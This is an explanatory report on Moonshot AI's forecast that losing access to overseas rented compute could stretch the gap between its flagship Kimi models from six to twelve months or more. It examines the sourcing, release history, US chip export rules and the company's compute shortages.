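# Moonshot AI's forecast that losing overseas computing power could double the time between its major models

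## What Moonshot expects, and who said so

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi AI models. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to twelve months or longer if it loses all access to computing power outside China, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. In that case, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Reuters reported this on 26 November 2026, a week after a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times published the report that day under the title *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

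Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. Its Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot publishes its flagship models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. It earns money from Kimi chatbot subscriptions (one plan costs 199 yuan a month) and from businesses that pay for access to the models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, put its annual recurring revenue, a gauge of future sales, at $300 million in June 2026. Kitson reported in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (2026) that by October investors valued the company at about $50 billion and it was aiming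 to list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

### Compute, chips and models

In AI, "compute" means computing power. People measure it by the number and speed of the chips, or by the operations the chips perform. AI developers need compute for training, which produces a model and includes the experiments before the final run and the refinement after it. They also need it for inference, which is running the finished model to respond to users' requests.

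The same chips can often train models or serve them to users, so the two jobs compete. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes this competition between research and inference at Moonshot. In July 2026, demand for the company's new model, Kimi K3, far exceeded forecasts and within 48 hours was close to the limit of what its chips could serve. Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions and said it would put all its existing compute into serving current subscribers, according to Yicai's *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (2026). Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open weights relieve some of that pressure, because other companies can run K3 on their own chips. Open weights help much less with training, because Moonshot still has to find the compute to produce K4.

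A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Kimi K2, Moonshot's July 2025 model, has about 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32.6 billion of them, or 3%, for any one token (a word or fragment of a word), according to systems-analysis.ru's *Kimi (Moonshot AI)*. These are called active parameters. The model sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. Active parameters matter for the forecast because the computing needed for the main training run grows roughly with their number multiplied by the amount of text, so the total parameter count can mislead about how much computing the run needs.

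K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report that K4 would be significantly larger and that Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's newest chips. If that is still the plan, Moonshot may lose computing power just when it needs more than it did for K3.

Chip counts are hard to compare without knowing which generation the chips belong to. Among Nvidia's AI chips, the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is newer and faster than the H100. Cornelißen reports in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) that the US rule sets its threshold at the performance of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. By that measure, one B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

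A developer can buy chips or rent them in someone else's data centre and use them over the internet. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from getting the most advanced processors, as Fortune (2026) explains, but a company in Beijing could still rent them in a third country, where the chips never had to enter China.

Renting also avoids the cost of buying the chips. At the end of October 2026, an hour on one B300 cost $7.72, according to an index that The Business Times cites. At that rate, renting a thousand of them for thirty days would cost about $5.6 million. That is much less than the price of a data centre, but a long training programme on many thousands of chips would quickly become expensive.

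A company that rents computing power loses it when the provider stops serving it, while a company with chips in its own building can keep using them after the rules on new sales change. Moonshot rents the compute for its training and gives priority to overseas providers, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Losing access abroad would therefore directly affect its training of new models. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* describes one such deal, for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Moonshot dropped after Washington announced the rule.

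Distillation means training a model on a more capable model's answers, which can save the developer much of the work of reaching the same ability alone. Reuters reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that the spread of distillation in China could undercut US limits on chips.

### The wording of the condition

In the opening sentence of the 26 November report, the interval "could double" if Moonshot "loses access to overseas computing power". In the stricter wording of the photo caption in The Business Times, the interval stretches if access "is cut off entirely". A company that lost half its rented chips would have lost access in the ordinary sense but would be far from completely cut off. Faisal's account uses the stricter wording for what the company internally expects, so the forecast should be judged by that version.

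Read strictly, the forecast covers one extreme case, a complete loss of overseas computing power. It gives no figure for a partial loss, such as Moonshot keeping a third of its overseas chips or replacing some of them in Europe, and there is no reason to assume that the delay would grow in proportion to the loss. It also doesn't estimate how likely a complete cut-off is. Companies plan for bad cases that they don't think probable, and this may have been such an exercise. The US rule alone does not cut Moonshot off completely, because it requires licences only above a certain amount of compute.

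"Twelve months or longer" has no upper limit either, which makes the forecast hard to refute. After a complete cut-off, a gap of eighteen months or even three years would fit it. If Moonshot kept part of its access and released K4 in March 2027, that would not contradict it. A new flagship well within a year of a complete cut-off would count against the forecast, but how much would depend on how far training had progressed before Moonshot lost the chips.

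Much also depends on what counts as a major release. Reuters counted Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the "usual" six months is based on only two gaps. The count does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Moonshot could keep publishing such updates every few months even if the interval in the forecast doubled, so customers might notice less of a slowdown than the forecast suggests.

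### One person's account

Most of what the public knows about Moonshot's forecast comes from one person, whom Reuters did not name. This person, who had knowledge of the company's operations, passed on its internal expectation that the time between major models could double. The date for K4 was the person's own estimate. The person also judged that computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. A second unnamed person described Moonshot's search for alternatives in Europe and among Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

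The forecast of a doubling comes from one source, though press coverage can suggest broader support. The Business Times credits "people familiar with the matter" in its opening sentence, but that sentence also covers Z.AI, a rival Chinese developer whose next model is late. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) attributes the doubling to "sources".

That person may well be right about what Moonshot expects. Somebody close to the operations is in a position to know the planning assumptions, and six and twelve months are easy figures to pass on correctly. But Moonshot's estimate could still be poor, even if the person reported it accurately. The judgement about capacity inside China is easier to check from outside, since it depends on how many suitable chips Chinese companies can make and rent out.

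The K4 date adds very little evidence of its own. K3 came out in July 2026, and twelve months later is July 2027, "around the middle of 2027". So the estimate looks like the short end of the forecast range applied to the next model, and it depends on the same condition. The doubling and the K4 date are therefore probably not two separate signs of trouble.

Anonymity also makes it hard to judge the motive for sharing the forecast. A company about to sell shares to the public has little obvious reason to spread a story about slower releases, which slightly supports the account. But a gloomy forecast could be useful to somebody who wants the US rule softened or more help from Chinese chipmakers. No public evidence shows which of these motives, if any, applies. The planned listing may bring firmer information, because a Hong Kong prospectus has to set out the main risks to the business, and Moonshot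 would have to describe its dependence on rented chips under its own name.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026 that "we knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Fortune reports. This on-the-record remark supports the unnamed person's account of a company short of chips. But Zhang added that the shortage had pushed Moonshot towards fundamental research and efficiency. A company that has already found ways to do more with fewer chips might find others, which gives some reason to doubt that the delay would be as long as forecast.

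### Expectations, targets and delays

An internal planning expectation is what people in a company think will happen under certain assumptions, and they can revise it without telling anyone. A public target is a date the company gives to the outside world. Moonshot set one for K3. *Kimi-K3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted down to the release of the weights on 27 July 2026. An announced delay is the company's own statement that it will miss such a date.

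The doubling is an internal planning expectation that depends on Moonshot losing its overseas computing power. The K4 date is less well supported, because it is one person's estimate of what would follow from the doubling. Moonshot has not announced a delay. That is slight evidence against one, since the company does publish bad news when it has to, as it did when it paused subscriptions in July. But companies seldom announce a delay that depends on something that hasn't happened yet.

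The same report also covered Z.AI, which had already missed a planned release. According to Reuters' sources, the company had intended to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November and had not done so. Moonshot's longer interval was only a possibility, but headlines that combined the two cases tended to present it as fact.

Coverage over the next two days gave the forecast more prominence than its condition, that Moonshot loses overseas computing power. Faisal put K4's "slip into 2027" in the headline and wrote in the opening paragraph that Moonshot "now expects its development cycles to double", mentioning the condition only further down. Radar Digital wrote that US restrictions "delay" both companies' models and gave the condition only in the body of the article. In the German headline, Cornelißen wrote that both models would "probably" come later. The text below it includes the condition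 and adds that all the details come from insiders.

The phrase about slipping into 2027 is also misleading, because K4 would arrive in January 2027 even if Moonshot kept to its usual six-month interval after July 2026. The forecast delay is from about January to about July 2027, and it would happen only if Moonshot lost its overseas compute.

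## Moonshot's major releases, July 2025 to October 2026

The forecast assumes that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and the release dates of the three models Reuters counted fit that well. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and K3 on 16 July 2026. The intervals were 200 and 170 days, an average of 185 days, or just over six months.

Sources differ by a day on K3's launch date. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) gives 17 July. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* dates both Moonshot's blog entry and its launch post on X to 16 July, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives the same day. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Counting to that date would make the second interval 181 days, still about six months.

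Two intervals are little evidence of a usual pace. If K3 had come out three months later, the average interval would have been about six weeks longer. A company with no fixed schedule could also have two gaps of similar length by chance.

One earlier model supports the six-month figure. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025, 172 days before K2. Including that interval, the three average 181 days. Moonshot's releases before k1.5 do not follow this pattern. The company launched the Kimi chatbot in October 2023, spent much of the following year extending the length of text it could handle, and announced a mathematics model, k0-math, in November 2024. The six-month pattern, if it is one, had therefore lasted only about eighteen months when K3 came out.

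### Releases outside Reuters' count

Moonshot released at least five other Kimi models in the same period. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether AI models can recognise AI-written text, lists an update of K2 on 4 September 2025 and K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Moonshot also released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, a programming model called K2.7 Code by mid-June 2026, and K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026.

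The average interval depends heavily on which of these count:

| Releases counted | Number of intervals | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| K2, K2.5, K3 (Reuters' count) | 2 | 185 days |
| The same, plus k1.5 | 3 | 181 days |
| Reuters' count, plus K2 Thinking, K2.6 and K3.1 Pro | 5 | 94 days |
| All eight releases from K2 to K3.1 Pro | 7 | 67 days |
| Models trained from scratch since July 2025 (K2, K3) | 1 | 370 days |

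Moonshot has released a new Kimi model every two or three months, but only one flagship trained from scratch since K2, and that came a year later. Whether six months is the right interval to double depends on how Moonshot produced each model.

### From K2 to K2.6

Developers train a model like K2 in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model with worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good scores.

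Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). The model's context length, the most text it could handle at once, was about 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

The main technical novelty was MuonClip, a version of Muon, an existing method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token, but in very large models some internal values can grow until training becomes unstable. MuonClip scales down the parameters responsible whenever those values pass a limit. Moonshot reported no "loss spikes" (sudden jumps in the model's error) during pre-training. This matters to a company short of chips because a bad spike can force it to restart from an earlier point and repeat days of computation.

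Post-training was harder for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the model graded its own attempts at these tasks against written criteria. Moonshot kept updating this grader using tasks with known answers to keep its judgements accurate. Within a week of its launch, K2 ranked first among open-weight models and fifth overall on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote.

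Moonshot released K2 Thinking, built on the same base model, in November 2025. It trained the model to reason at length and use tools such as web search while reasoning, for 200 to 300 steps in a row without human help. Moonshot also doubled the context length to about 256,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, ranked K2 Thinking first among open-weight models.

Moonshot released K2.5, which could process images and video as well as text, in January 2026. Developers had usually added images late in pre-training, after a model had already learned from text. According to *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), mixing in a smaller share of images from an early stage worked better, and this joint training improved the model's handling of both text and images. Moonshot also trained K2.5 to divide a large job among many copies of itself working in parallel. The release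 again put Moonshot at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking of open-weight models.

K2.5 was no larger than K2. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as a model of one trillion parameters with 32 billion active. According to Moonshot's model card for K2.5, the company continued pre-training from K2's base model on about 15 trillion further tokens of text and images. This saved Moonshot the work of designing a new model, but very little compute. The further training used almost as much data as K2's original run, with the same number of active parameters, so the two runs needed about the same amount of compute.

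Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after it released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026. It led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index, though DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released at about the same time, narrowly beat it on half of the tests. K2.6 looks like a refinement within the K2 family. K2.7 Code, which followed about two months later, still had a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to Techyon's *Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.7 Code*, so Moonshot had evidently not moved to a larger base model.

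### K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 was new in almost every respect. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as K2, and 104 billion of them are active, 3.2 times as many as in K2. Its context length is about a million tokens. In each layer that has specialised parts, or "experts", the model uses 16 of 896 for each token, according to its Hugging Face page.

Moonshot also changed how the model uses earlier text. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length and becomes very large at a million tokens. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token. The other 24 layers still use the full text, so the model can find details missing from the summary. A second change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer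 draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, whereas older designs add them all together.

Moonshot estimates that these changes, along with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 in turning compute into capability, which would mean it could have matched K2 with about two fifths of the original compute. Moonshot instead built a much larger model, so total compute probably rose. Neither the announcement nor the model page gives the number of training tokens, but even if K3 used only as many as K2, its main training run would have needed 3.2 times as much compute.

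In independent tests at launch, K3 scored close to the best American models. It scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that this ranked fourth among 580 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, while the next open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 was second only to Fable 5 on a separate test of office work involving many steps and documents.

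Moonshot charged accordingly, at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Gordon (2026) adds in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. These analysts had therefore underestimated how fast a Chinese developer could move under the existing export controls.

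K3.1 Pro followed in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3, made with much more post-training compute than K3 received. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task at once. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) gives it 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives 3 trillion, which seems to be a rounded figure.

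K3.1 Pro was a large upgrade over K3. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 11 points more than K3, and ranked fourth, China Daily reports. K3 had scored above 55 in July, but Artificial Analysis later changed the tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* uses version 4.3.2 of the index, so its scores can't be compared with K3's July score. Moonshot also cut the price of output to $10 per million tokens.

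### The $4.6 million training cost

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Moonshot's K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The figure, which is very low for a leading model, has been widely repeated. If that were the whole cost of a new model, losing some overseas chips would be a fairly small problem, since Moonshot could rent replacements almost anywhere.

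In a question-and-answer session on Reddit a few days later, Moonshot's team replied that the figure was not official and that the training cost was hard to quantify because much of it went on research and experiments.

A rough calculation suggests the figure may cover the chip time used to train K2. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so K2's 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens would require about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot trained K2 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of the maximum. At that rate, the job would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

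This is close enough to $4.6 million to suggest that the figure covers one successful pre-training run of K2, priced as if Moonshot had rented every chip by the hour. The match could be a coincidence, since both the 40% and the $2 are assumptions. But if this interpretation is right, the $4.6 million leaves out the later training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking.

A figure of this kind usually leaves out failed runs and the small experiments that decide the design. It also excludes salaries, data and the cost of chips that sit idle between jobs. These omissions can be larger than the cost of the run itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and Z.AI, two Chinese developers that disclosed their accounts when they went public. The same was true at OpenAI. There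 are no comparable accounts for Moonshot, but its answer on Reddit suggests the same.

Moonshot probably needs several times as much compute to get from one model to the next as it uses in the final training run. Losing chips could therefore delay K4 by slowing the experiments done months before that run begins.

### New base models and refinements

Each of Reuters' three models followed a very large pre-training run: K2 from scratch, K2.5 by continuing from K2, and K3 from scratch again. Of the releases it left out, K2 Thinking and K3.1 Pro were refinements of existing base models, and K2.6 probably was too. Six months is therefore a reasonable figure for the time between Moonshot's largest training runs, and Reuters' count is sensible for judging the effects of a compute shortage.

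Refinements followed these runs at fairly regular intervals. K2 Thinking came 118 days after K2, K2.6 came 83 days after K2.5, and K3.1 Pro came 99 days after K3.

A shortage would probably affect the two kinds of work differently. Pre-training a model of K3's size normally requires thousands of chips to work on the same job for weeks or months, with constant, fast communication between them. If only half as many chips are available to rent, the run takes about twice as long, unless Moonshot makes the model smaller or trains it on less data. Chips scattered across several small data centres are a poor substitute because the connections between sites are too slow.

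Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among separate groups of chips, because much of the work is running the model on practice tasks to see how well it does, which can be done in parallel. Moonshot can also stop at almost any point and release what it has. But K3.1 Pro shows that refinement at this scale now takes substantial computing power, and it would compete with customers' use of whatever chips remained. A severe shortage could slow refinements as well, though probably by less.

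K4 is harder to compare with past releases. If it is to be significantly larger than K3, Moonshot will presumably have to train it from scratch, and the Kimi K series has had only one interval between models trained from scratch, which was 370 days. By that measure, a K4 released in mid-2027 would be on time rather than half a year late.

Neither baseline is clearly right. Moonshot spent part of the year between K2 and K3 on the large K2.5 run, and might have finished K3 sooner without that run. It also worked on several generations at once. Moonshot had already published Kimi Delta Attention in October 2025, in a small experimental model, Kimi Linear. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) likewise links K3 to work on architecture and training that Yang had presented at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. So K3 took much longer to develop than the 170 days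 between K2.5 and K3, and work on K4 may have started well before K3 came out.

AI may also be shortening development time. Moonshot says in its K3 announcement that, late in development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that control how chips carry out each calculation. Better kernels allow more training on the same chips. If K3 and K3.1 Pro are doing this work for K4 from the start, the past intervals between models may overstate how long K4 would take with the same compute.

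## How Moonshot came to depend on rented chips abroad, 2022 to October 2026

Moonshot has never been able to buy Nvidia's best chips legally. The United States imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 (Fortune, 2026), a few months before Yang co-founded the company. By 2026 Moonshot was renting the computing power it used to train its models, and it preferred providers outside China.

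### How the controls left renting open

The 2022 rules required a licence to ship a chip to China if it exceeded two limits, one on its computing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, and Moonshot later trained K2 on H800s. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits, which ended sales of the H800 to China too. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory.

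The 2023 rules also required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to Malaysia. Moonshot therefore couldn't avoid the controls by building its own data centre in another country. But a Thai or Indonesian company could generally buy the chips without a licence, and the rules did not stop it from renting them to Chinese customers.

Suppose a Thai company fills a data centre near Bangkok with Blackwell chips. Moonshot rents some of them, sends its programs and training data over the internet, runs the job from Beijing, and then copies the finished parameters home. At one byte per parameter, K3's parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No chip has entered China or changed owner, so BIS has no export to license.

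American officials knew about this gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import, and so the number available to rent. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main requirements took effect. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote use of a chip as an export, but it was still a proposal when K3 came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. On 6 November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) still described the sale of cloud computing to Chinese companies as a loophole in American law.

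### The January 2026 change

Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security started from a presumption that it would refuse applications to export Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and similar chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would instead judge each application on its merits.

To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 for "total processing performance" and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The score is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so the change did not help Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips.

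Among other conditions, the exporter could ship no more than half as many of the chips to China in total as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export. The exporter also had to list any remote users located or headquartered in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so Moonshot had a better chance of getting H200s approved for Beijing than for a data centre of its own in Singapore.

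Some officials in Washington feared that such sales, though meant for commercial use, would strengthen China's military, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China would give Huawei and other Chinese competitors less reason to catch up.

The change seems to have made little difference to Moonshot. Particle News reported in late February 2026 that H200 shipments were still stalled. Reports in July on the chips Moonshot was using mentioned Blackwells and H20s, but no H200s.

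### Why Moonshot rents

Moonshot had the money to buy at least some chips. It had raised over $5.5 billion by July 2026, including more than $2 billion in May, according to an investor document that Reuters saw and The Standard reported. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone quote an analyst who put the price of a rack of Blackwell chips at $4 million to $6 million. Such a rack usually holds 72 chips, so each chip costs roughly $56,000 to $83,000.

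At the October rental price of $7.72 an hour, the same money would rent a chip for ten to fifteen months of continuous use. An owner also has to pay for electricity and a building. Even without export controls, renting may therefore be better for a developer that needs thousands of chips for a few months and fewer while it plans the next model. Renting also makes it easier to switch to newer chips.

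Moonshot could also rent inside China, but supply there is tight. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, mainly rent from public cloud providers or build their own clusters, according to a Jiemian News report cited in TrendForce's *Moonshot Suspends Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Compute Crunch; Microsoft Reportedly Weighs Adoption*. Those providers have limited capacity, and building a cluster takes a lot of capital and time. A foreign provider could offer newer chips sooner.

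Price may be another reason to go abroad. In a deal dated August 2026, Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), according to financing documents reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States.

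Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it had no business relationship with the servers' owner, Lingmeixin, and had not taken part in or approved the financing. Lingmeixin, which describes itself as a drone distributor, bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. It borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank for the purchase, using the servers and the supposed Moonshot contract as security. Lingmeixin therefore had a reason to show the bank a well-known customer, whether or not it had one. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records. Someone may have corrected an error or tried to hide a real deal.

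Even if the deal was real, it covered only 256 chips, at eight per server. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would need about five months to repeat K2's main training run, and more than fifteen months for K3's if Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2. Moonshot could use them for experiments or to serve customers, but not to train a flagship model in a reasonable time.

### Where Moonshot's chips are

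Moonshot prefers overseas providers, as Faisal reported, but no public source gives the share of its computing power that is abroad. The forecast can't be tested properly without that number. A complete cut-off might set Moonshot back only a few months if it does a third of its training in Thailand and Indonesia, but it would have to rebuild almost everything if it does nine tenths there.

The most detailed account of K3's training suggests that at least part of it happened in China. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwell ones (*Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*). According to a Tom's Hardware summary of The Information's reporting, two Chinese companies had Blackwell chips in their data centres despite the US export ban and China's own import restrictions.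 Neither had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centres.

Slow connections between sites normally make this difficult. If the account is right, Moonshot has solved at least part of this problem, so scattered replacement chips would be more useful to it than to most developers. Any Blackwell chips it uses in China would also remain available if it lost its computing power abroad.

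Moonshot reportedly uses H20s for inference, and it recommends at least 64 of them to run K3. At one byte each, the model's parameters alone would fill the memory of about 30 standard H20s, which have 96 gigabytes each. The rest of the memory is needed for long documents and for serving many users at once. The H20's memory makes it much better for inference than for training. To write each new token, a chip has to read a large share of the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than computing speed.

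Losing overseas chips would probably disrupt training more than the Kimi chatbot. Most of the H20s Moonshot uses are probably in China, since Nvidia made that chip for the Chinese market, but they would be a poor substitute for lost Blackwells in a large pre-training run.

### The accusation of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of using banned Nvidia hardware (Quartz, 2026). He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. The GB300 combines B300 chips with an Nvidia processor that manages them. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American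 models.

The two claims about chips differ legally. Selling GB300 servers to a Chinese company without a licence would break US export rules wherever the servers were installed, but renting chips in Thailand was generally still allowed. A Quartz photo caption combined the claims, saying Moonshot had acquired servers in Thailand, but Kratsios had not said where the acquired servers were.

Press accounts of the post mention no invoices, photographs or other public evidence. The people who spoke to The Information confirmed part of the accusation, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell chips. They add some weight to it because they were apparently separate from the White House, but Moonshot could have rented all the chips rather than bought them. The coverage of the accusation includes no reply from Moonshot about the hardware. Moonshot's November denial concerned the Qingyang documents,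 which describe a deal made after K3 came out.

The accusation put Moonshot's chip supply at risk. A BIS spokesperson said the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, according to The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. One possible outcome was that Moonshot would be added to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology, though an administration official described talks about this as preliminary.

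Kratsios's claims also matter for the forecast. A rule against remote access could remove much of Moonshot's training capacity if the company mostly relies on chips in Thailand, but if it has acquired many servers and keeps them in China, the rule would not affect those. Stan reports that SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have already reached China, so large-scale smuggling is plausible. Nobody has shown publicly how many of those chips Moonshot uses.

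### The July subscription pause

Moonshot's shortage became public on 19 July 2026, when it paused new Kimi subscriptions to keep all its computing power for existing subscribers. It planned to reopen them gradually as new capacity arrived, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote on X, referring to graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia makes for AI. The Standard reports that Moonshot also decided to split its membership into two plans, one of them only for programming, to match its computing power more closely to how people used it.

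The pause is good evidence of an inference shortage. Moonshot was turning away paying customers just as it was looking for new investors and preparing to list its shares, so it had a strong reason to avoid pausing. But a sudden rush can overwhelm a company that normally has enough chips, and Moonshot said demand had been far above its forecasts.

The shortage began before K3, and later events suggest that it continued. In 2024 Moonshot turned down business partnerships because it didn't have enough computing power, according to Huxiu. In October 2026, after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, subscribers on the 199-yuan and 699-yuan plans complained of reaching their limits after a few complex tasks. A developer compared two 699-yuan accounts and calculated that the old plan had provided about 1.94 times as much usage as the new one, valued at Moonshot's prices for business customers. This was a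 single test of 49 requests. Moonshot had also cut its prices for business customers by about a third, so part of the difference may come from cheaper tokens.

AI agents carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and can use millions of tokens on one job. China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as in December 2025, Huxiu reports. Serving demand on that scale soon takes as much computing as training a model. Processing a token for a user takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the main run would have needed as many operations as processing about 46 trillion tokens for users. A company serving 1% of China's daily total with a model of K3's size would process that many in a little over nine days.

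Moonshot therefore has to divide its chips between serving customers now and developing a model it won't release for months. Giving more chips to customers keeps subscription income coming in but may delay the model, while reserving more for research makes customers wait or leave. Pre-training competes less with customers for chips, because H20s are less suited to it than Blackwells and Moonshot would gain little by moving them there. Reinforcement learning competes more directly, because H20s can run the model on its practice tasks.

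The pause doesn't show that Moonshot lacked chips for training. It had just finished K3, so it might have had idle training chips it could use to serve customers, and it still ran out. It's also unclear whether "all" its computing power included Blackwells set aside for K4. If it did, serving customers was already delaying the next model in July, months before the US restricted remote access.

### The search for chips for K4

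Moonshot was already planning K4 in July. It wanted the model to be significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more Blackwell chips to train it and later models, two people with knowledge of the matter told The Information. The two people gave no parameter count, so the extra computing power needed is uncertain. Developers often train larger models on more text. If K4 had 50% more active parameters than K3 and 50% more training text, its main training run would take 2.25 times as much computation as K3's.

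Finding that much computing power would have been difficult even without new restrictions. Moonshot reportedly had to combine chips from two companies to train K3, and it had needed more chips to serve customers since the launch. By autumn it was also seeking chips in Europe and had arranged a $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia. The planned size of K4 may therefore explain part of the delay in the forecast. With the computing power it used for K3, Moonshot might still release another model of K3's size within six months but need longer for the K4 it planned.

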